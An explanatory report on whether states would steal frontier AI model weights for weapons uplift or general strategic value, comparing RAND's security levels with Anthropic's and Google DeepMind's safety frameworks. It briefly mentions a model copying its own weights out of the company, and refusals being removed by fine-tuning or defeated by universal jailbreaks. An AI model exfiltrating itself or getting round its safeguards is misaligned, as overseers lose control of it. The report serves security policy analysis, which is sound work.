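# Why States Would Steal Frontier AI Models: Weapons Programs or General Strategic Value

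## The question, and what stealing a model means

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced systems of its day. Training one takes many computer chips, a great deal of data and many skilled people, but the result is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Developers and governments therefore worry about theft, especially by foreign states, whose intelligence services have means that ordinary criminals lack.

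Defending a model against such a service costs money and slows research, so a developer needs a rule for when to start. Some developers' safety policies have tied the decision to weapons uplift, which is how much a model adds to an actor's ability to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such a policy sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability fixed in advance, at which it calls for stronger safeguards, including security against states.

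Whether weapons uplift is a good trigger for protecting a model depends partly on why states would steal it. A state might want the model to speed up a weapons program. It might also want the model for its general strategic value, which includes its use in cyber operations, military and intelligence work, economic gain and the state's own AI research. If general strategic value is enough to motivate a theft, a model can become a target before it can help anyone build a weapon, and a threshold set at weapons uplift would trigger protection too late.

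### What the thief gets

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A developer starts with an architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, and training adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organization RAND, single out the weights because everything that went into the training ends up in them. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which anyone who copies the weights avoids.

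Nevo and colleagues say a thief needs only two more things to use the copy. The first is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. They put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words), so a billion tokens would have cost under $5,000 at 2024 rates. The second is the model's architecture, which more people inside a company have to know and which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights.

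The thief can then run the copy anywhere. When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. It can do none of this when a foreign intelligence service runs a copy on its own machines. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that behavior is stored in the weights, so whoever holds them can remove it by fine-tuning, a short period of further training on chosen examples. The developer cannot recall the copy either. As of 2024, Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

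Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the training methods, data, chips or staff needed to make the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, distinguishes weights from algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Weights give their holder a working capability at once, while an insight can improve every model its holder trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A state that had obtained the method before its publication would have had no finished model, only an advantage that grew with each generation. It would also have needed chips, data and engineers to exploit the method, whereas a state can use stolen weights even if it could never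 have trained the model itself.

The distinction is not absolute, since weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Otherwise, a stolen model captures a developer's progress only up to the time of the theft, and it becomes outdated. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. How much this matters depends on the state's purpose. A state that wants to keep up with rivals in AI loses most of its gain as those rivals develop better models. But if the stolen model can already help with a particular harmful task, a better model elsewhere does not reduce that help.

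Stealing a model's weights also differs from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. A state that can get most of what it wants this way has less reason to steal the weights.

### RAND's two scales

Nevo and colleagues interviewed about thirty experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and built two matching scales. The first ranks attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The second ranks protection by security level, from SL1 to SL5, and each level is meant to stop attackers in the OC class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales in 2026.

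| Attacker class | Typical attacker | Rough size of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3: likely stops them |
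| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

State-level security, meaning protection that should withstand state intelligence services, begins at SL4. OC4 is the first class that includes foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups, and Nevo and colleagues judge that the top cyber-capable nations can run operations of this size more than 100 times a year. They list 38 attack methods, of which eight to a dozen (the report gives both figures) are feasible for states but probably not for anyone else. A developer that meets every SL3 requirement may have no defense against them.

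In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 unattainable. They thought the missing measures could take around five years to develop and deploy, probably with help from the national security community. So "secure against states" can mean able to stop most routine operations by intelligence agencies, or able to stop even the highest-priority operations of the most capable ones.

The classes describe operations rather than countries, so a great power can mount a low-budget OC3 attack, and a poor state may have nothing better. The upper end of the scale is much less certain than the lower end. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on what it takes to stop states ranged from the view that SL3 measures are enough against everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

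The scales do not determine which level a given model needs. Nevo and colleagues say explicitly that their levels connect security measures with likely outcomes, and that somebody else has to choose the outcome. SL4 requires considerably greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and at SL5 security takes strong priority over keeping a service available. Because of these sacrifices, developers need a trigger for moving to a higher level, instead of all adopting the highest one immediately.

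### The argument for a weapons trigger

The case for using weapons uplift as the trigger comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A sufficiently capable model gives weapons uplift to states.
2. States would steal the model for that reason.
3. Therefore the capability threshold for weapons uplift should trigger state-level security.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 2 gives one reason for theft, but that reason would have to be decisive, or at least the first to appear as models improve. If a model becomes worth stealing for its hacking skill a year before it could help a weapons program, both premises can be true and the trigger will still come a year late.

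A second gap is between "states would steal it" and "this calls for state-level security". Perhaps the only states whose weapons programs would benefit cannot mount an OC4 operation. SL3 would then stop them, and the premises would support less protection than the conclusion calls for. A third gap is between the theft and the claim that developers should prevent it. Developers have a duty to prevent a theft at great expense only if serious damage would follow, and neither premise includes a claim about damage.

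Each gap belongs to a different question. Motive is why a state steals, capacity is which states are able to, and harm is the damage that follows a successful theft. RAND's attacker classes concern only capacity. A model's usefulness for weapons is a fact about harm, and states' ability to steal it is a fact about capacity. Together, these facts don't show that states will steal the model for weapons, because that is a question about motive.

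The three do not always go together. A mature program, one that already has the experts, materials, facilities and test data it needs for working weapons, may have little to learn from a model, even if the state behind it has a first-rate intelligence service. A moderately resourced program, which has some experts and money but is still limited by gaps in knowledge or practice, could gain a good deal more, though its government may be much less able to steal the model. A theft can also cause harm unrelated to its motive, because the weights contain all of the model's capabilities. A state that steals a model for cyber operations also gets whatever the model can do in biology. It can use that capability later, pass the weights to an ally or have them stolen by someone else.

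The expected damage from one state is roughly the chance that it tries to steal a model, times the chance that it succeeds, times the harm if it does. Motive mainly affects the first factor, and capacity the second. If any of these three factors is very small, the expected damage is small too, even if the others look alarming.

People disagree about the trigger. Some defend the argument roughly as it stands. Others think states want general strategic value, so weapons uplift is the wrong capability to watch. Still others think the level of security should depend on the harm a theft could do, whatever the thief intended.

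### The motive test

The motive test asks whether a state would still attempt the theft if the model gave no weapons uplift. A simple decision rule makes the question precise. A state attempts the theft if

p × (W + S) > C

where p is the chance of success, W the value to the state of the weapons uplift, S the value of everything else it could do with the model, and C the cost of the attempt, including any retaliation. Removing the weapons uplift sets W to zero and leaves p × S > C. A state that meets this second condition would steal anyway. A state that meets the first and fails the second steals only because of W.

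The rule is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a similar comparison, in which actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring.

Two cases show how differently the test can come out. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of value, and describe no real state.

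| Invented case | p | W | S | C | p × (W + S) | p × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.2 | 5 | 80 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| State B | 0.03 | 100 | 40 | 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

State A is skilled at theft but has little to gain in weapons. Its attempt has an expected value of 17 and a cost of 10. Without the weapons uplift, the expected value is still 16, so removing all weapons knowledge from the model would not change A's decision. State B is bad at theft, but its weapons program badly needs help. Its attempt has an expected value of 4.2 and a cost of 3, so it goes ahead. Without the uplift, the expected value would be only 1.2, and B would not make the attempt.

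For B, the weapons uplift alone would be worth 0.03 × 100 = 3, which only equals the cost, so B also needs some of the other value to make the theft worthwhile. "Only because of W" means that the theft would not happen without W, not that W is the sole purpose.

Dividing both sides of the rule by p shows that the total prize, W + S, must exceed C/p, which is 50 for A and 100 for B. Weapons uplift changes the decision only when S alone is at or below C/p and W + S is above it.

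Better security raises the hurdle, since it lowers the chance of success and may raise the cost. If new defenses cut A's chance from 0.2 to 0.12, its hurdle rises to about 83. A still attempts the theft (0.12 × 85 = 10.2), but would no longer do so for S alone (0.12 × 80 = 9.6). The result of the motive test is reversed, even though A's wishes have not changed. At a chance of 0.11, A gives up altogether. Whether weapons uplift "is the motive" depends on both what the state wants and how well the developer guards the model.

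Real values for these quantities are hard to find. C may be lower than it looks because states reuse their hacking tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than building the capability from nothing, as Nevo and colleagues point out. For many thefts, the risk of retaliation may make up most of C. The chance p applies to a single attempt, but a state can try again. Ten independent attempts at 0.03 each give about a 26 percent chance of at least one success, at ten times the cost if the state makes them all. W and S should count only gains beyond what the state could get from openly published models, distillation or its own developers, so a good free model lowers both.

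The rule also assumes that a state decides as a single calculating actor. An intelligence service may well steal a model first and look for uses afterwards, without anyone having estimated W and S separately. The test still applies, because it depends on what would have happened without the uplift, not on what anyone wrote in a plan. The argument about triggers should start by comparing S with the hurdle. If S alone clears it, the size of W does not affect whether the state attempts the theft.

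## The case for tying state-level security to weapons uplift

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states this position most clearly. The policy is a voluntary set of rules that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In March 2025 the company added a capability threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs, and it expected such models to need protection against theft by states. Within a year it had removed states from the wording and turned the protection into a recommendation for the whole industry. The main reasons for tying security to weapons capability still apply after those changes, but most of them concern the harm a theft could do, not the thief's motive.

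### ASL-3 and ASL-4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, with higher numbers meaning stricter measures. Each level has a deployment standard, which limits misuse by people with ordinary access, and a security standard, which protects the weights. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security should protect strongly against most attempts to steal weights, and Anthropic expected meeting that standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

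Version 2.2 of the policy, a small revision from May 2025, lists the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. They include criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and Anthropic employees. State programs are on the list only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. ASL-3 is not meant to stop a state that targets Anthropic specifically, with newly developed attacks or a compromised insider. That puts ASL-3 close to RAND's SL3, although Anthropic did not define it in RAND's terms.

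ASL-4 would have filled the gap, but Anthropic never wrote out its contents. In version 2.1, Anthropic described ASL-4 security only in the entry for models that dramatically accelerate AI research, as protection against theft of the weights by state-level adversaries. The entry for state weapons programs refers to the same standard without describing it, so readers need both entries to see that weapons uplift called for security against states. Weapons uplift was also never the only trigger. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced version 2.0, had already linked AI research to "potentially ASL-4 or higher standards" before any threshold for state weapons programs existed.

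### Who gains at CBRN-3 and CBRN-4

Version 2.1 had two weapons thresholds. One, CBRN-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year but no initial expertise. CBRN-3 required ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated as a precaution for Claude Opus 4.

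A model would reach Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold if it could substantially improve what "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams could develop, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. In an appendix, Anthropic reduced this to whether the model could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

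The comparison uses the mature program as its benchmark. A state that already has such a program would gain nothing by reaching that level, so the threshold concerns states with less advanced programs. The comparison also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although CBRN-4 covers all of them. The team of biologists need not work for a state, which makes Anthropic's later change of wording less abrupt than it looks.

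Anthropic left targeted state attacks out of ASL-3 because it expected further testing to confirm that a model at that level would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. On this reasoning, a state might well steal a model that had reached only CBRN-3, but the developer could accept the risk because the theft would hardly make the state more dangerous. CBRN-4 marks the point at which that stops being true. The reasoning holds only if "harm" means catastrophic harm of the kinds the policy covers, since a state could do plenty of damage by using the same model for espionage or repression.

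### From state programs to well-resourced teams

Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold twice in 2026, in version 3.0 (February) and version 3.3 (May). Version 3.4 (July) keeps the May wording.

| | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
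| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Novel chemical or biological | Novel chemical or biological |
| Help from the model | Substantial uplift | Significant help | Takes the place of a scarce, world-leading specialist |
| Scale of damage | Not specified | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's own plan | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3 | At least ASL-3 |
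| Advice to the industry | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic has not named states as the beneficiaries since February 2026, but they still fit its description of a well-resourced team. Version 3.4's example is a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A moderately resourced state program meets that standard, though a wealthy private group could too.

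This weakens the link between the threshold and the security. When the beneficiaries were states, the protection clearly had to withstand them. A private group with a few million dollars could not run an OC4 operation, so SL3 might be enough against it. Anthropic deals with this by making the recommended level depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible system of governance, but leaves the reader to assume that those attackers include states. Version 3.4 mentions users backed by "top-tier states" only under automated research. That threshold lists weapons development among its fields, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under it.

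The move from a company plan to an industry recommendation matters more in practice. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was prepared to delete a model's weights if it could not give them ASL-3 security or an adequate substitute. For novel weapons, it now plans to extend ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on policy for the most worrying threats. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It kept a promise to delay development if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But that promise applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only the weapons threshold would not trigger it.

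In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to the limits of what one company can do alone. It had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and governments had been slow to act. Its test results were also too ambiguous to persuade others. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, but slower studies, including a laboratory trial, were inconclusive. The company considered defining ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

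These reasons concern feasibility and don't weaken the case for the weapons trigger. They are also weaker than they seem. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible, but it recommends SL4 for novel weapons, and RAND described that level as costly rather than out of reach. Still, the episode shows a practical weakness. If a trigger requires security that a developer cannot provide, the developer must stop or change the rule, and Anthropic changed the rule before it had to choose.

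The revision in version 3.3 was narrower and, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), was meant to track the threat of concern more closely. In its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, Anthropic labels the threshold for novel weapons CB-2. CB-1, the successor to CBRN-3, covers known chemical and biological weapons. For CB-1, the company plans to maintain ASL-3 and advises the industry only to take precautions against opportunistic theft. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one system card, lists weight security among the CB-1 safeguards.

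*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's view that the new wording only clarifies the old. According to Anthropic, its earlier arguments that particular models fell short of CB-2 remain valid. ConductAtlas points out that this is the company's own judgment and that outside reviewers may disagree. The new wording gives them some reason to, because it lowers the damage required from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it, while also requiring that a model be able to stand in for a specialist of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. A model could plausibly cross one version of the threshold and not the other.

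### OpenAI's biological thresholds

According to Anthropic, OpenAI adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of biological and chemical capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process using connected equipment without human intervention.

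OpenAI's High threshold corresponds roughly to Anthropic's CBRN-3. Its Critical threshold resembles CB-2 more than CBRN-4, because the beneficiary is an expert and OpenAI does not mention a state program. OpenAI required a defined set of security controls for High. It had not yet specified any for Critical, and committed to halting further development until it had. That commitment is stricter on paper than Anthropic's response since version 3.0, but it leaves open whether the eventual standard would have to withstand states.

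OpenAI also attached the same High security controls to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a model that became dangerous in cybersecurity first would get the controls before it could help with a weapon. Because weapons uplift is one of several triggers, OpenAI does not need to predict which capability states will want first.

### The reasons for choosing weapons

Under Anthropic's general principle of proportionality, the strictest safeguards should go to the models that pose the greatest risk. Weapons uplift is a natural candidate for those safeguards because the possible damage is so large. CB-2 concerns events at least as bad as a pandemic that killed millions. The damage is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall stolen weights or a contagious agent that has begun to spread. These reasons concern the harm a stolen model could do, so they hold whatever the thief's motive.

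Weapons uplift can greatly strengthen the case for guarding a model even if it doesn't make theft more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing a model regardless of what the model can do in biology, and the theft would cause 10 units of damage through hacking and espionage. The expected damage is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Now suppose the next model also gives weapons uplift, and its theft carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cause 10,000 units of damage. That adds 100 units to the expected harm of a theft, so the overall expected damage becomes 0.2 × 110 = 22, eleven times as high as before.

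In this form, the argument now depends only on some chance of theft, whether for weapons or any other reason, and some chance that someone then uses the weapons capability. The second probability matters most, and nobody can measure it reliably. If it is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected damage rises only from 2 to 2.2, and weapons uplift hardly affects the decision.

Another harm-based reason to tie state-level security to weapons uplift is that defenses may not improve enough to offset it. When Anthropic set its CBRN-3 threshold, it argued that the capability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage, with "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". A model that finds software flaws, however, can help defenders repair them, so in 2025 Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations and kept them under assessment,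 noting that defensive uses might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. This difference is probably the best argument for putting weapons before cyber operations as a trigger.

The answer is weaker for state programs than for amateurs, though. Anthropic gave it only for CBRN-3, where the danger comes from a large number of new attackers. CBRN-4 adds few attackers and makes each of them more capable. A defender of the threshold could argue, plausibly, that preparing for a novel weapon is harder than preparing for a known one, but Anthropic did not make that argument in its policy.

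Only one of the usual reasons for tying state-level security to weapons uplift concerns motive. A state with a partial weapons program can use a model's help and may have an intelligence service able to steal the model. A wealthy terrorist group might have the same use for it but lack the means to steal it. If a significant number of states have both the need and the means, weapons uplift could be what leads them to attempt a theft, as with State B in the motive test.

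There is little direct evidence that states would steal models for weapons programs. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that an Anthropic investigation found actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. WDBO did not name the actors, so nothing in its account ties them to a state, and trying to use a model is different from stealing one. The investigation, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic also does not appear to think that weapons come first for the states it worries about most. In its position on open-weight models, it ranks military use and surveillance by authoritarian governments first and calls cyber and biological misuse a "secondary concern".

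A state with no use for weapons uplift might also pass stolen weights to an ally whose weapons program needs them, or to an armed group that acts on the state's behalf. This is again a reason about harm, and it answers the objection that the states best at theft have the least to learn. A defender of the trigger does not have to find one government that is both able to steal a model and in need of the uplift.

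If stolen models spread beyond the state that took them, however, the threshold at CBRN-4 may be too high. A model at CBRN-3 can already help people with an undergraduate education, and a state that stole one could pass it to them. Anthropic accepted the risk of such a theft on the grounds that the model would not make the state itself more dangerous, but this leaves out everyone the state might share it with. Anthropic partly addressed this in version 2.2, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's refusals) is more likely to cause that than a theft. A state that passed a model to one trusted group would add only a few users, but one that published the weights or lost them to a careless ally would add many.

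## The case that general strategic value is what states want

The central claim of the case that states want a model for its general strategic value is that a state with a mature weapons program would steal a sufficiently capable model for its other uses alone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 only for models that can automate AI research, and much weaker protection for models that help people build weapons. Its reasons for these recommendations supply much of the case.

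### The thresholds and SL2+

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each marks the lowest level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, has five.

| Threshold | What the model does | Recommended security | Main reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | These actors probably can't steal at OC3 level |
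| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | Automated defense and social adaptation can limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behavior where the stakes are high | SL2+ | Harm develops slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | SL3 | A thief could advance faster to more powerful models |
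| Full automation of AI research | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon go far beyond the other thresholds |

SL2+ is the company's own addition to RAND's scale. It starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The company's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated team for insider risk, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. Staff would also run untrusted inputs in isolated environments and review training data for signs of tampering.

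RAND's SL3 also covers insiders and criminal syndicates, so it overlaps with SL2+. But Google DeepMind reserves some important measures for SL3, such as preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone. SL2+ therefore addresses some OC3 attackers but falls short of SL3, the level RAND designed to stop them. SL2+ includes test attacks that imitate advanced persistent threat groups (skilled intruders who often work for governments), but defending against states is not part of its stated purpose.

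Version 3.1 introduced SL2+. Google DeepMind had previously recommended SL2 for the misuse thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the AI policy research group GovAI. The commentary welcomes the change but says Google DeepMind could better justify its choice of thresholds. That criticism matters because the choice of a CBRN threshold largely determines the recommended security level.

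### Weapons uplift and the ability to steal

Google DeepMind's reasoning about weapons runs as follows:

1. Defenses against some CBRN threats are hard to build, so the theft of a model with this capability could be very damaging.
2. The actors likely to gain most from the model have low to medium resources.
3. Such actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at OC3 level.
4. Security designed to stop OC3 attackers is therefore unnecessary, and SL2+ is enough.

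The first step concerns harm and the third capacity, and the company accepts the great harm because it considers the theft unlikely to succeed.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the actor who steals the model is the one who uses it for weapons. That assumption fails if a state steals the model and passes it to the actors in the second step. Google DeepMind mentions leaks when it describes the harm, but in arguing for SL2+ it considers only whether those actors could steal the model themselves.

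The second step also has a gap, because state programs could still gain something even if actors with modest resources gain most. The threshold does not address uplift to state programs, and the company has no equivalent of Anthropic's CBRN-4. Version 3.1 added a lower CBRN threshold, for harm that is "significant but not severe", but this threshold also concerns actors with low to medium resources. The name "CBRN uplift level 1" leaves room for a second level, but the company has not defined one.

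"Medium resourced" could include a poor government's program. The third step would then be a strong claim, because most governments could afford an OC3 operation. Google DeepMind does not try to settle the empirical question of whether weak programs lack the means to steal.

If its reasoning is right, though, it supports the strategic-value position by elimination. The states that can steal a well-guarded model mostly don't need help with weapons, and the actors who need that help most can't carry out the theft. Any theft by a capable state would then have some other purpose. This inference depends on the claim that the same actor rarely has both the need and the ability, and a single government with both would be an exception.

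### Why interest from states does not raise the level for cyber

Google DeepMind concedes that models which greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", and it mentions no weapons program. Yet it recommends the same SL2+ as for CBRN uplift. It reasons that defenders can automate their own work and society can adapt after a theft, so higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

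The company expects that a state might steal such a model but judges that the damage would be tolerable. Anthropic had a similar reason for setting no cyber threshold in 2025.

If a state uses a stolen model to find flaws in widely used software, defenders with an equally good model may find and repair the same flaws. But defenders can adapt to a theft only if they know about it, and an intelligence service has good reason to keep it secret. Many organizations are also slow to install repairs, so a state could keep using flaws that defenders had already found. Automated defense therefore reduces a stolen model's value most against well-maintained targets, which a state may not choose.

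Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that the company could not rule out that its newest model, before safeguards were applied, was approaching the cyber threshold or the CBRN threshold for biological information. Zvi quotes this finding in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The report also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components are becoming automated. Being unable to rule out that a model is approaching a threshold is weaker than finding that it has crossed one. Still, a model may already interest states for cyber operations while the threshold that calls for SL4 remains some way off.

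If states want models for cyber operations first, a trigger at full automation of AI research could come even later than the weapons trigger. That is a problem for anyone who wants a trigger based on AI research because they think the weapons trigger comes too late.

### Why AI research gets the highest level

Google DeepMind has recommended its highest security for AI research since it first attached security levels to its thresholds. The company's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that if the ability to accelerate or automate AI development spread without control, society could find it much harder to manage the pace of change. In version 3.1 of the framework, the company divides this concern between two thresholds.

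At the lower capability level, acceleration, a thief could use the model to develop more powerful systems and other dangerous capabilities faster. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 and warns that the consequences of theft could be long-lasting. It does not recommend a higher security level because it expects acceleration to come from systems that combine several models with a company's working methods, so someone who stole only the weights would miss part of what made them useful.

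The reason for stopping at SL3 no longer applies to a model that can do all the work of a research team. Anyone with that model and enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities well beyond the other thresholds. The company says this could be catastrophic if nobody has an effective defense against a thief's rapidly improving AI, so it recommends SL4 even if that substantially hinders innovation.

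Defenders can study a stolen hacking model's abilities and learn to counter them, but a thief could use a stolen automated researcher to keep building models with abilities defenders have never seen, including better hacking and, eventually, help with weapons. Because the danger includes everything those later models might do, the company does not need to predict which use a thief would choose.

This reasoning fits a rival state well, since a state is more likely than a criminal gang to have the computing power. But Google DeepMind refers to an actor with adequate resources, and does not say that states would steal the model to speed up their AI research. It also wants security to stop a model from copying its own weights outside the company, which would not involve a thief. The recommendation is good evidence of what the company considers most harmful, but only indirect evidence of what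 states want.

The acceleration threshold also comes late. A model reaches it only once it "has been used to accelerate AI development", and by then a state could have had months to steal the model. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly earlier to warn that a model is getting close, and it can use measurements of its own research progress. But an alert starts an assessment and a response plan, and SL3 security takes time to build.

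The levels are also recommendations to the whole industry. The company says that all frontier developers must adopt SL4 in particular, because one firm's precautions achieve little if a thief can take a similar model from another. It may accept less security on its own models if other developers protect similar models no better, or if it decides that releasing the weights openly would do more good than harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve developers' policies and warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. A state looking for general strategic value would benefit from lower standards, since it can choose the least protected of several similar models.

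Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold, in version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, followed a similar ordering. A model would reach the threshold if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. Anthropic defined this as two years of average progress in a single year, observed or projected. Because a projection was enough, a model could in principle reach the threshold before the acceleration happened.

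AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, the standard meant to withstand states, and the company expected that it might need even more. The threshold did not mention weapons, so a model with no useful knowledge of biology, chemistry or nuclear physics would still have needed protection against states if it sped up AI research enough. For both companies, then, a model could require state-level security without providing weapons uplift.

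### The argument from an AI race

Neither company explains at length why a state would want an automated researcher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did so in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then advance quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He argued that the first state to build it would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. That would give China an overwhelming reason to steal from American AI companies, and he thought their security was much too weak to prevent it.

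In 2024 Aschenbrenner considered algorithmic secrets a more urgent concern than weights, because researchers were then working out the methods that later systems would depend on. He expected the weights to matter most once a model could do AI research itself. A rival that stole them then could immediately automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish even if the rival had been far behind.

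A stolen model that can do AI research can help the thief train better models, which answers the objection that stolen weights soon become outdated. The thief still needs enough chips to run many copies of the model and test their ideas, the same condition that Google DeepMind attaches to its SL4 reasoning.

The essay argues from incentives, so its conclusion depends on its forecast of AI progress. If automated research leads to an explosive advance, a theft at the right moment could be worth almost any risk. If progress stays gradual, because experiments take time or chips run short, the same theft would give only a temporary advantage, and a state might wait or copy what others publish. The argument also holds only if governments believe in the race when they decide whether to steal, whether or not they are right.

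Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning more recently. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he is "90% sure" the headline is true and fears that theft could wipe out the American lead at any time. NDTV gives no evidence for his estimate. Even if he is right, the presence of spies would show that China has access to the companies but would not show which capability it wants.

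### A mature program and the motive test

The arithmetic of the motive test explains why a mature weapons program matters so much to this position. The weapons uplift W is decisive only when the other value S does not clear the hurdle C/p alone but does so with W added:

C/p − W < S ≤ C/p

Weapons uplift therefore changes the decision only within a range of S as wide as W. Suppose the hurdle is 50, in the same invented units as before. If a state's weapons program would gain 40 from the model, the uplift is decisive when S is above 10 but no higher than 50. If a state has a mature program that would gain only 2, the uplift is decisive only when S is between 48 and 50. This second state would steal the model with or without the uplift if S were 60, and wouldn't steal it in either case if S were 30.

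By definition, the range disappears as W approaches zero, and a state with nothing to gain in weapons either steals the model for its general strategic value or does not steal it. The claim that such states would steal also requires S to exceed the hurdle.

Advocates of this position have good reasons to think that states would often want a model for its general strategic value. One theft could help a state's hackers, armed forces, intelligence analysts and AI developers, so even moderate gains for each may add up to a large strategic value. General improvements in a model increase several of these gains at once, whether or not they make it more useful for weapons programs. In a race, a state may also value a stolen model partly because the theft reduces a rival's lead.

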